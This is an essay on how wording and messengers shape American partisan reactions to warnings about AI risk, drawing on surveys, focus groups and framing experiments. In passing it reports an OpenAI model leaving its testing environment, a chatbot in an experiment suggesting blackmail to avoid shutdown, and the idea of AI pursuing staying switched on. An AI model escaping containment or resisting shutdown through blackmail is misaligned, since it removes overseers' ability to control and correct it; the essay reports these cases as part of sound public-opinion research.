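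Yet in that plan the White House also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and the renamed American center kept the job of testing models for national security risks. Officials kept some of the work that people worried about superintelligence want, even though they had dropped the word "safety". Work on discrimination did worse because officials rejected its aim as well as the word.

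A lobbyist visiting the Commerce Department in 2025 would have been wise to say "security" or "standards". The renamings are much weaker evidence about voters, because few of them know the institutes' names. But officials can make a term partisan as well as respond to terms that already are. A voter who had no opinion about "AI fairness" may place it on the left after hearing Trump attack "woke AI".

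### What voters make of the AI terms

Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey shows which subjects conservatives care less about, but not how they respond to particular words. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that participants rated 16 worries about AI from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned", and that conservatives and progressives did not differ significantly in overall concern.

More conservative participants were slightly less worried about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). Politics accounted for about 5% of the variation in the first worry and less than 3% in the second. Travis M. treated correlations of 0.15 or less in either direction as negligible, so the result for bias was just above the threshold. None of the other 14 worries, including superintelligence, exceeded it. Eleven months before Trump's hoax posts, Travis M. concluded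 in a shorter account, *What's scaring people about AI?*, that AI did not appear to be a partisan issue.

Participants were rating problems rather than the words used to describe them. A conservative may understand "AI discrimination" and think it matters less than other things, in which case a synonym won't change that view.

The survey offers a hint that the political associations of "bias" seem to come from the words around it. The word appeared in two of the 16 worries, and about half the participants read an example of each. The example for bias and discrimination was police arresting Black people more often than white people for the same crime, and the one for "ideological bias" was a Google image generator that drew some of America's founders as Black. Conservatives worried less about bias and discrimination, but not noticeably less about ideological bias. Trump's officials, too, objected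 to "fairness" but were happy to fight "ideological bias".

| Term | Evidence of left-wing coding | Evidence of voters' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | Campaigners' opinion | None |
| Bias | The British institute stopped focusing on it; American officials kept only "ideological bias" | Conservatives slightly less worried about discrimination, but not about ideological bias |
| Equity | Trump's order against DEI | None for the word; conservatives slightly less worried about inequality |
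| Misinformation | White House recommendation to remove it from the risk guide | The top worry in the Clearer Thinking survey, with no notable difference by politics |
| Responsible AI | Reported removal from research agreements | None |
| Regulation | Leading Republicans argue against it | 54% of Republicans told ABC News's pollsters in October 2026 that the government did too little of it |
| AI safety | Renamed institutes, reported removal from agreements, campaigners' opinion | None that separates the word from the policy |

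Officials and voters can differ widely on "misinformation". The White House wanted the word gone, but conservatives in the survey worried about AI misinformation roughly as much as progressives did. The survey's definition mentioned deepfakes and large numbers of fake accounts. A conservative who associates the word with removing posts from social media might react differently to it without that definition, so a campaigner could say "fake videos" instead.

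"Regulation" doesn't seem to be poisonous either, although conservatives may like particular safeguards better than "more regulation" in general.

Safe to Say, a messaging service for campaigners who want AI rules, advises clients to avoid the term "AI safety" because it is becoming partisan. It checks its advice against simulated audiences of congressional staff, reporters and voters, whose answers may differ from those of real people. It also advertises a 60,000-person study in which changing "ban" to "standards" shifted support by 9 to 20 points. But bans and standards are different policies, and someone who understands the question can support safety tests and oppose a ban. The shift therefore doesn't show that the choice of word lost any support.

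A fair test would describe the same requirement to everyone, such as proving that people can shut a system down, but vary whether it is called "an AI safety law", "AI regulation" or just "a law". Researchers would need about 1,600 people for each wording in each party to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

Some terms cause problems unrelated to party. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises speakers to replace "existential risk" with "human extinction" and "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control", because newcomers don't know the jargon. The center also treats worry about bias as a way into the subject. Someone who fears that AI will pick up human prejudices already suspects that it won't learn what its makers intended, which is close to the fear about superintelligence. This is good advice when the listener raises bias first, but a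 speaker shouldn't start with bias in front of strangers.

### Wording experiments on climate and race

The largest effect of a single word comes from American research on carbon pricing, published in 2010. Psychologists offered people a choice between two otherwise identical products, one of which cost more because it included a charge to reduce carbon dioxide. For example, a flight from New York to Los Angeles cost $345, or $352 with the charge. The psychologists called the charge a "carbon tax" for some people and a "carbon offset" for others.

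In the first study the explanation of the charge also differed slightly. In the second, with 337 people, the only difference was the word.

| Share choosing the dearer product | "Offset" | "Tax" | Cost of "tax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, Democrats | 56% | 50% | 6 points |
| First study, independents | 49% | 28% | 21 points |
| First study, Republicans | 53% | 13% | 40 points |
| Second study, Democrats | 64% | 62% | 2 points |
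| Second study, independents | 63% | 37% | 26 points |
| Second study, Republicans | 58% | 26% | 32 points |

The psychologists also asked people in the second study to list their thoughts as they decided. Republicans who read "tax" tended to think first of reasons to buy the cheaper ticket. People usually find fewer reasons for whichever option they consider second, so the word may have influenced their choice before they had thought much about the charge.

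In a third study, the psychologists told people which option to think about first. When this reversed the usual order, the parties no longer differed significantly. But only 46% of Republicans who read "tax" managed to start with reasons for paying it, and those who did may have disliked the tax less to begin with.

The effect was large, but the choices were hypothetical and the first study included only about 60 Republicans. "Tax" is also an unusual word, because it names something American conservatives have opposed for decades and suggests compulsion even when the text leaves that open. "Regulation" is the nearest equivalent in the AI debate, while "responsible AI" has no comparable history.

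In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) report a 2009 experiment that asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was happening, using one name or the other. Among Republicans, 60.2% believed in "climate change" but only 44.0% in "global warming". Democrats gave almost the same answer to both, 86.4% and 86.9%. The gap between the parties was therefore about 26 points with "climate change" and 43 with "global warming".

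Schuldt and colleagues searched the websites of 26 think tanks and found that nine of the 12 conservative ones used "global warming" more often than "climate change", while 10 of the 14 liberal ones used "climate change" more often. Republicans were more likely to believe in the phenomenon when it was called "climate change", the term liberals preferred, so this result doesn't show that a left-coded word repels them.

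Schuldt and colleagues attribute Republicans' greater belief in "climate change" than in "global warming" to what the words mean. A cold winter seems to disprove warming but not change, and "global warming" more strongly suggests that humans are to blame. Their question also asked whether the world's temperature had been "going up" in one version and "changing" in the other, so some Republicans may simply have accepted the weaker claim. People who warn about AI could likewise mistake agreement with a weaker claim for persuasion if they replaced "AI could kill everyone" with "AI poses challenges".

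Later researchers found a smaller effect. Schuldt and two colleagues reported that Republicans were also less willing to limit emissions to reduce "global warming" than "climate change" when the question came straight after one about whether the phenomenon existed, according to the University of Florida's Real Good Center. Soutter and Mottus tried to replicate the original experiment in *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"*. Their dataset, published in 2020, covers Britain, the United States and Australia in 2018 and 2019. The journalist Jesse Singal, who reviewed the replication for the British Psychological Society, concluded that a change as minor as wording rarely alters beliefs on such a contentious issue. He suggested that climate change had become more political since 2009, so people held more tightly to their side's view.

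The research closest to the worry about "equity" is on race. In 2021 the political scientists Micah English and Joshua Kalla gave 5,089 Americans descriptions of progressive policies. The policies were a $15 minimum wage, student debt relief, looser housing rules, the Green New Deal, Medicare for All and marijuana reform, according to Slow Boring's *If you want to talk about racism, talk about racism*. Some people read a neutral description. Others also read that the policy would help with economic inequality, racial inequality or both.

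The class argument raised support by 0.09 on a seven-point scale, which English and Kalla translate as 2.1 percentage points. They found that neither the race argument nor the combined argument had a detectable effect on the whole sample (both quoted in Jabberwocking's *Should Democrats Emphasize Racial Justice?*). Several commentators nevertheless told Democrats that talking about race would lose them support, and Slow Boring called the race arguments "mildly counterproductive".

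The results by party explain some of the confusion. The combined argument raised support among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans, according to AlterNet's *The media grossly distorted a new study about Democrats and race* (2021). The class argument raised support among Democrats without lowering it among Republicans. If people react similarly to arguments about AI, a speaker who warns about superintelligence and adds that minorities will suffer most might gain a little support on the left and lose a little on the right.

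That pattern also depends on the audience and how the argument is made. In an experiment with 2,320 voters in Los Angeles County, *Race- and Class-Based Messaging and Anti-Carceral Policy Support* (Brock-Petroshius and Gilens, 2025) tested longer messages arguing for less reliance on police and jails. The messages that discussed both race and class did best. One of them raised support for the policies among Black and Latino voters, but none had a significant effect on white or Asian voters. Los Angeles is far more Democratic than the country as a whole, so the result is weak evidence about Republicans.

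### Losing liberals, or one's own supporters

A campaigner who avoids left-coded words can put off liberals instead, with phrases like "American dominance" or "Silicon Valley elites". No published experiment seems to have tested this with AI. The best evidence comes from *Political framing for climate policy support* (Lindahl, Engström and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 4,520 people in Sweden in early 2023 about policies that would raise the price of fuel.

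Everyone read an introduction to the policies. One version used language taken from left-wing and green politicians, about a just transition and making Sweden the first fossil-free welfare state. Another mentioned economic growth, technical innovation and value for money, as politicians on the right do. A neutral version used neither kind of language. People then rated their support for 12 policy packages from 1 to 5.

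| Average support | Neutral words | Left-green words | Right-liberal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning voters | 2.98 | 2.90 | 2.88 |
| Voters in the middle | 2.84 | 2.76 | 2.82 |
| Right-leaning voters | 2.67 | 2.64 | 2.68 |

Left-leaning voters supported the policies most when the wording was neutral, and slightly less when it used their own side's language. Right-leaning voters hardly reacted to either version. Lindahl and colleagues suggest that left-leaning voters already supported the policies and disliked feeling pushed, or that they expected researchers to be neutral.

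No change from the neutral version is larger than a tenth of a point, and the difference between the left's and the right's reactions could easily be chance. So the table is weak evidence that political language does harm, but it gives no sign that such language helps. It also counts against the fear that plain wording loses committed supporters.

American results are mostly similar. Democrats accepted an "offset" about as readily as a "tax". Lindahl and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Republicans supported clean energy policies more when the stated reason was pollution or energy security instead of climate change, while Democrats supported them equally either way. But in another experiment they cite, talk of national security could make Republicans think climate policy less important, so an argument that seems conservative doesn't always appeal to conservatives.

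All of these experiments measured agreement in a survey. Activists might agree with a plain statement but be less inclined to march for it, especially if they joined the cause out of anger at billionaires or concern for people AI has already harmed. English and Kalla's results hint at this, since Democrats supported policies a little more when the description appealed to equality than when it made no appeal.

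### When a coded word matters most

A coded word may have more influence before people know where their party stands. In October 2020, Ali, Beramendi and colleagues (2026, *Race, redistribution, and partisanship*) reminded some Americans that COVID-19 had hit Black and Hispanic communities hardest. The reminder lowered Republicans' support for redistributive policies. In March 2021, a stronger reminder had no effect on Republicans, although it reduced non-Republicans' support for higher taxes on income and wealth.

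Ali and colleagues argue that Republicans were unsure of their party's position in 2020, because Trump's administration was paying out generous relief, and that they took the mention of race as a clue to that position. By March 2021 a Democratic president was doing the spending and their party opposed it, so on this account Republicans no longer needed the clue. The researchers devised this explanation to fit the results, so it still needs a separate test.

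If they are right, coded words now matter less in an argument about whether AI could destroy humanity, since Republicans have heard Trump's answer. Coded words may matter more in an argument about a particular AI law, because Republican politicians disagree about those laws. *Climate Change Versus Global Warming* (2016) reports that labels have more influence on people whose beliefs don't match their political identity. A Republican who privately fears superintelligence is one of those people, so campaigners may need to choose their words most carefully with such a listener.

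### One warning in three vocabularies

The versions below are untested illustrations. Each is a warning about losing control of AI, and italics mark claims that aren't in the plain version.

| Part | Left-coded | Right-coded | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is building it | Big Tech *billionaires are racing* to build AI smarter than any human. | Silicon Valley *elites are racing* to build AI smarter than any human. | AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than any human. |
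| The danger | Nobody knows how to control it, and *marginalized communities will suffer first*. | Nobody knows how to control it, and *America could lose its sovereignty*. | Nobody knows how to control it, and humans could lose power for good. |
| The request | We need *responsible AI regulation that puts equity first*. | Make them prove that *Americans* can shut it down before they build it. | Make them prove that people can shut it down before they build it. |

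Only "Big Tech" and "Silicon Valley" are close to simple substitutes, here for "AI companies". The other changes alter the speaker's claim. A speaker who says "racing" accuses the companies of haste. In the left-coded version, the speaker also predicts who will suffer first, which may be true of lost jobs but has no obvious basis if a superintelligence takes control from everyone. The speaker also replaces a specific test with a general call for regulation, which a company could satisfy without showing that anyone can switch the system off.

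The right-coded version keeps the test but gives the switch to Americans. A listener could take this to mean that a superintelligence would be safe under American control, and someone who thinks nobody can control it would disagree. If conservatives preferred this version, they might be responding to the familiar vocabulary or to the promise of American control. A speaker who wants a worldwide halt could honestly use the vocabulary but not make the promise.

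## Who should deliver the warning: experts, company heads or other people?

In focus groups in the summer of 2026, conservative Americans were not persuaded by hearing that the heads of AI companies feared a catastrophe, but a real incident involving an AI model did worry them. Experiments on other subjects suggest that it makes little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivers a message, but that politicians who speak against their own party's position can be unusually persuasive. No published experiment seems to have tested the same warning about extinction from AI on Democrats and Republicans while varying only the messenger.

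### Experts and everyone else

Most people can't work out for themselves whether anyone could control a superintelligence, so they rely on experts who have studied such systems. Experts may also take a personal risk by speaking, which makes their warning easier to believe. A researcher who says that their own field could kill everyone risks losing friends and job offers. Jacob Coxon had the expertise and took such a risk when he accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives as he left Anthropic.

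Computer scientists may know how an AI model works, but that doesn't tell them how much economic growth to give up for safety. According to APS News (2024), Pew found that 58% of Democrats but only 26% of Republicans thought scientists made better decisions about science policy than other people. A Republican might therefore accept a scientist's account of the danger and ignore the same scientist's advice about a ban. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 Americans how future debate about AI policy should be divided between science and the public's values. On average, they gave 57% to science and 42% to values, on which a computer scientist has no special authority.

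Someone from outside the field can offer a shared identity instead of expertise. A pastor or a conservative radio host already has an audience that trusts them on other matters, and neither needs an AI company's goodwill. They also reach people who wouldn't attend a lecture on AI. But when asked how they know, they usually have to cite an expert, so the expert's credibility still matters even though the audience first hears the claim from someone they trust.

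| Speaker | Why an audience might believe them | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | They understand the technology and may lose standing by criticizing it | They disagree in public, and many Republicans distrust them |
| Company heads | They see systems before the public does | They profit if people think AI is powerful |
| Party figures | Their own side already trusts them | The other side doesn't |
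| Clergy | They have moral standing and no stake in the industry | They lack technical knowledge and have concerns of their own |
| Parents | Some have seen a chatbot harm their child | That harm is very different from extinction |
| Online creators | Viewers chose to follow them | Campaigners may be paying them |

### Whom each party trusts

Americans trust scientists more than most other potential messengers. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans in an October 2025 survey of 5,111 adults were at least fairly confident that scientists serve the public's interests. Republicans' confidence fell by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and has hardly recovered. Among all adults surveyed, 77% had confidence in scientists, 75%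 in the military, 57% in religious leaders, 37% in business leaders and 27% in elected officials. A retired general might therefore be a better messenger than a senator.

People who work on AI get less of this trust. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national samples to rate scientists on five-point scales. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, against 3.56 for scientists in general. The two groups were closer on competence, at 3.65 and 3.91. AI scientists did worst on whether their work has unintended consequences, so people who hear an AI researcher warn about such consequences may agree about the danger and blame the researcher.

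However, AI scientists divided liberals and conservatives much less than other scientists did. Liberals' overall rating of AI scientists was only 0.28 points higher than conservatives', compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues similarly found that Republicans and Democrats saw AI as about equally risky for society but differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. Both surveys came before Trump called the danger a hoax, and conservatives may now see scientists who warn about AI as his opponents.

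Scientists can lose one party's trust by openly taking the other's side. In an experiment published in 2023, Zhang told a random group of Americans that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less. They were also less likely to ask for its articles on COVID-19 vaccines, and they trusted scientists in general a little less. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement did little to change anyone's opinion of the candidates. An AI safety group that endorsed a Democrat would risk losing Republican listeners for almost no gain.

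Scientists can seem partisan even without an endorsement. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (2018) reports that warning about a disputed risk can change how listeners see a scientist's politics and credibility. It also notes that many Americans can't name a living scientist. A campaigner may therefore get more from Geoffrey Hinton's reputation by explaining that he helped invent the technology than by giving only his name.

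AI companies have the opposite problem, because Republicans trust them more than Democrats do. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026. The Harris Poll, which conducted the survey, attributes the change partly to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI and partly to Democrats' fears about jobs and concentrated power. Anthropic, which had refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, had a gap of only one point.

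People can trust a company's products without trusting its leader. In a Morning Consult survey published in *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), only 12% of US adults agreed that AI companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. Yet across ten AI brands, the share of people who trusted a brand exceeded the share who distrusted it by an average of 18.8 percentage points among Republicans and 10.9 among Democrats. About three-quarters of adults had no opinion of Anthropic or of Elon Musk's xAI, so when a campaigner says that Anthropic's chief executive is worried, most listeners may not know why they should care.

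### The dial tests of summer 2026

Engagious tested warnings credited to company heads with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, on July 28 and 29, 2026, it used a script that cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

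For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the three men in the script with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model left the environment where the company was testing it. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them, and Engagious judged the persuasive effect sizable.

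The script that worked with men and women of both ideologies put its points in this order:

1. **Current problems:** jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and loss of privacy.
2. **An emerging problem:** the incident with the OpenAI model.
3. **Future problems:** people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. **Government action:** particular rules, needed because the leading companies have not taken safety seriously.

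In Engagious's first round, starting with everyday harms didn't by itself make later claims about catastrophe believable. Engagious had expected these familiar problems to give the speaker enough credibility, but the speaker also needed a real example between the two. This refines the advice to begin with everyday harms.

Under the proposed rules, the Department of Energy would test AI systems, companies would have to report worrying incidents and keep a "kill switch", and the United States would tighten export controls on AI chips. States could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centers. After hearing about the risks, conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation, but they preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or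 officials would enforce them badly.

*AI Toplines* (2026), the full results of the AI Policy Institute's June poll, gives some support to the conservatives' preference. Respondents read that government tests would check whether AI could help with cyberattacks or biological and nuclear weapons, and that critics feared government influence over private companies. After reading both arguments, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported the tests. Republicans also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 61% to 25%. These results show that most Republicans accept particular safeguards, but the poll didn't test the phrase "more regulation", so they don't show that the phrase would do worse.

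Other differences between the groups were smaller. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips. Some conservative men objected that American rules would not bind China, though most of those who raised this supported a binding international agreement. An argument that AI makes people "dumber" failed in the first round because users didn't think it was happening to them. Its replacement, the argument that AI is dehumanizing, did better, especially with liberals.

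Engagious also played an optimistic script to represent the other side. Participants disbelieved its promises about health, food and the economy, and rejected the idea of AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. This is encouraging for campaigners, but an AI company with a large advertising budget could probably write a better script.

### Why the dial tests can't isolate the messenger

Engagious removed the names of Musk, Altman and Amodei and added the incident at the same time, so the results don't show that conservatives distrust them. Conservatives might have found the incident just as alarming if the names had stayed. The second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which gave people a familiar comparison, and participants mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious rewrote the argument about dehumanization too, so nobody can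 tell how much each change contributed.

The narrator delivered the warning and only cited the three men as evidence. Hearing that Musk is worried is different from hearing Musk explain why. A conservative might also respond quite differently to Musk than to Amodei, whose company had fought the Trump administration. To separate the effect of the names from that of the incident, researchers would need a survey experiment with at least four scripts: names only, incident only, both, and neither.

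A good story might have worked no matter who told it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read about an AI risk, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons, through either one victim's story or statistics about the scale of the problem. Both versions raised concern, but the victim's story raised it more. The OpenAI incident was also a story, though without a victim of that kind, and it replaced a bare appeal to authority.

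Republicans trust OpenAI more than Democrats do, which makes the conservatives' reaction more puzzling. One explanation is that people who trust a company expect it to deal with its own problems, so its chief executive's warning doesn't alarm them. Another is that they like the products but suspect the executive of wanting rules that would hurt smaller competitors. JD Vance had made that argument about AI regulation.

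An incident soon becomes political. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, said the OpenAI case should scare everyone and accused Trump of protecting the industry. The Washington Post's editorial team objected to the word "escape", which suggests that the model wanted to get out, and preferred "leak", which blames the company. A conservative who first hears the story from Murphy may dismiss it. The warning could instead come from both parties. According to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act to deal with models that escape their guardrails.

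### Experiments that changed the speaker

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta's experiment on AI and the environment, published in 2025, gives a cleaner test than the dial groups. The researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Each text was either positive or negative about AI's effects on the environment and credited its information to either scientists or a news report.

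Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The table shows how much each text changed the average rating relative to the control group.

| Text | Credited to scientists | Credited to the news |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The text's content changed opinions by about 50 points between the positive and negative versions, while its source changed them by two points at most. Among the many other outcomes, the source clearly affected only people's preference for a refrigerator with AI features. With so many comparisons, that result could easily be chance.

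The experiment was a weak test of messengers, however. The two versions of each text gave the same facts and figures, and differed only in the source they linked to and a few words naming it, such as "a recent scientific study" or "a recent news article". Participants saw no name, face or party, and the questionnaire didn't ask about their politics. If scientists persuaded Democrats better and the news persuaded Republicans better, the two effects could have canceled out. The study suggests that a brief mention of the source matters little, but it provides almost no evidence about how persuasive Bannon or the Pope would be.

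Politicians can be more persuasive when they speak against their party's usual position. In an American experiment published in 2018, Benegal and Scruggs corrected misinformation about scientists' agreement on climate change and varied the source of the correction. The correction persuaded people most when it came from Republican politicians, because listeners couldn't dismiss it as ordinary partisanship. Its effect also depended on the listener's own party.

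For AI, this suggests that a warning from a Republican would be more useful than the same warning from a Democrat, particularly after Trump's posts. Such a warning also acts as a party cue, showing other Republicans that they can hold the same position. But the climate experiment was about a scientific consensus, and AI experts have not reached one about extinction. A Republican senator could truthfully say that many leading researchers are worried, but this is a weaker claim than saying that nearly all scientists agree.

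*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 635 Chinese adults each read a mock social media post about an AI risk, credited to scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science personalities or an AI. The researchers measured how credible the post seemed and how much participants feared AI. The data are public, so others can compare the six sources. The results may not apply to American voters choosing between party figures.

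### Do company heads discredit the warning?

Company heads seem to speak against their own interest when they warn about their own product, but critics think the warning serves that interest. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects their reasons. Talk of extinction makes the technology sound powerful, which is good publicity and attracts investment. It gives executives influence over regulation, because they can present themselves as the only people able to help. It also lets them ask for rules on future systems while avoiding questions about copyright and surveillance today.

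Some people who fear extinction from AI also object to company heads delivering the warning. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety*, an online forum post, says that ordinary people "smell a rat" when either man mentions safety. It argues that anyone who hears that AI might kill everyone expects the speaker to say "shut it down" next. When the speaker goes on building AI instead, listeners conclude that the warning is hype and become suspicious of independent campaigners too. Nate Soares similarly argues that a mild request makes a grave warning sound insincere.

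One reply to the post was that there are many reasonable policies between a ban on new data centers and cheering for the companies. An executive might also sincerely believe that a careful company should reach superintelligence before a careless one. That position is consistent, but it takes much longer to explain than "shut it down", and a suspicious listener may not wait for the explanation.

Nobody has measured how much company heads damage the warning, and the dial tests are partly evidence against the complaint, because liberals found the executives' fears fairly convincing. Executives also know what their newest systems can do before release, while an independent scientist may have to guess. A campaigner could point out that even the people who profit from AI say they are afraid of it, without asking anyone to trust them, much as a lawyer uses the admissions of a hostile witness.

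Executives also lose authority when they contradict one another. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued for open models, and Amodei called for compulsory safety testing. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) notes that each had a different theory of the danger. Amodei published his proposal on July 27, the day before Engagious began focus groups in which it asked participants to take his fears seriously.

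### When experts disagree in public

Scientists disagree more openly than executives do. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction, while Yann LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, dismisses the danger. People who can't follow the technical argument need another way to choose between experts, and party loyalty is an easy one. A campaigner who relies only on "experts say" can therefore lose the argument as soon as an opponent mentions LeCun.

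How much experts disagree depends on the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and professionals, about a tenth of those invited. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% said people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought AI that outperforms the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. An article on AI campaigners in The Philadelphia Inquirer said that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that the whole human species is in imminent danger.

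Field also found that many experts knew little about the arguments. For example, 63% had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may look for the arguments. In either case, knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on whether it will stay under control.

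Admitting the disagreement seems wiser than hiding it, since an audience will probably hear about it anyway. The Harvard event is a little encouraging because newcomers left more worried even though, as Kestin and Soares describe, it included a two-sided conversation and a question session after Soares's talk. Among attendees who called themselves experts, 20% lowered their estimate of the risk and nobody raised theirs. The same speaker can evidently affect newcomers and specialists differently, but without a second speaker to compare, nobody can say how much Soares himself contributed to these results.

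### A list of unlikely allies

The October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence was an attempt to solve the messenger problem by using many messengers at once. Its signers included five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and the former senior national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Trump's earliest supporters, also signed, taking a position far from the White House's. By Benegal and Scruggs's logic, Moore and Bannon should have been the most valuable signers for reaching Republicans.

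A list like this could persuade people because its members agree on so little else. It could also fail, because a conservative who sees Beck's name will also see Rice's and may distrust the statement. Nobody seems to have run the inexpensive test of showing people the same statement with different signers.

The organizers released a poll with the statement. Respondents answered before the public saw the list of signers, so the poll shows how many people already agreed with the statement but can't show that the signers persuaded anyone. In the poll, 30% of US adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% said developers should wait for confirmation that they can make it safe and controllable. Transformer reported that 5% favored unregulated development.

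### Clergy and parents

Religious leaders have moral standing and no stake in the industry, and the Vatican had an especially promising opportunity in the United States. Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?* reports that Vance, the country's most prominent Catholic politician, told an interviewer in 2025 that the American government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI but the Church was. That November, Pope Leo XIV met technology executives and campaigners, including Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer died by suicide after using a chatbot.

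Parents like Garcia have an authority that scientists lack, because they are describing what happened to their own families. Ward's experiment suggests that such stories raise concern more than statistics do. But Garcia can testify only that a company released a harmful product, not that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A campaigner who moves straight from the first claim to the second is using a grieving parent's story to support something it doesn't prove.

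Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) covers unemployment, autonomous weapons, misinformation and the concentration of power, and accepts AI if people use it responsibly. Activists had petitioned Leo to take the possibility of an AI that ends civilization more seriously. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #74* points out that the encyclical doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, although a Vatican document of January 2025 had discussed these ideas.

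Independent messengers decide for themselves what to say. The Pope can help people who want rules for AI, but they can't honestly cite his encyclical as a warning of extinction. His independence was also open to question, because the Vatican invited Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, to speak at the launch. Critics said Anthropic was contributing to the risks the Church was warning about.

The encyclical's effect on American opinion is unknown. Transformer reports that a comparable encyclical, Pope Francis's *Laudato Si'* on climate change, moved the polls only slightly. But Leo XIII's 1891 letter on industrial labor helped inspire child labor laws and shorter working hours over the following decades, and a survey a month after it appeared would have missed most of that effect.

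### Paid online creators

Online creators can reach the many people who don't seek out videos from AI safety groups. The videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel received a combined total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

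Other groups are spending money in the same way. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of what they made was about AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe.

These figures measure reach. A view doesn't show whether someone watched to the end or changed their mind, and ControlAI's figures don't show how many viewers were conservatives. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, but it got 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, using a detail from the research paper. Nobody knows whether the people who clicked because of the new title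 believed him.

A large audience can still make up for weak persuasion. If one in ten of ControlAI's own 8,000 viewers signed a petition, it would gain 800 signatures. A creator with 1.6 million viewers would match that if one in 2,000 signed. A campaign could compare creators by giving each a separate link and counting the signatures, though this would miss people who changed their minds without signing.

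Paying creators makes them harder to trust because they are no longer outsiders without a stake. SciShow's Hank Green said he took a range of views seriously and wanted viewers to hear them, but that he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His openness may make skeptical viewers more willing to listen, but his credibility is of limited use to campaigners because he isn't vouching for their claim.

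Some campaigners also want a wider range of creators because they worry that most people who warn about AI are white men with technical jobs, and that other people will decide the issue isn't for them. The evidence on women gives some reason to doubt this. American surveys have found women more supportive than men of a pause and of regulation, and Laughlin reports that 12% of women but 25% of men feel very positive about AI. If male messengers were putting women off the subject, one might expect the opposite.

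However, these surveys didn't vary the speaker, and women might become even more worried if more women gave the warning. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow who was born in Kenya and lived in London for most of her adult life, has an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in the African diaspora. She talks mostly about jobs. Her followers might believe one of her videos if someone else had made it, but they probably wouldn't have seen it.

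## When moral language helps and when it backfires

Moral arguments can turn people against a technology, but in experiments on surveillance and hiring software they worked only about as well as arguments about cost. The moral arguments also made people see the question more as one of right and wrong, a change psychologists call moralization, and in one experiment they made people less willing to compromise. No published experiment seems to have tested whether condemning the people who build AI helps or hurts warnings about existential risk.

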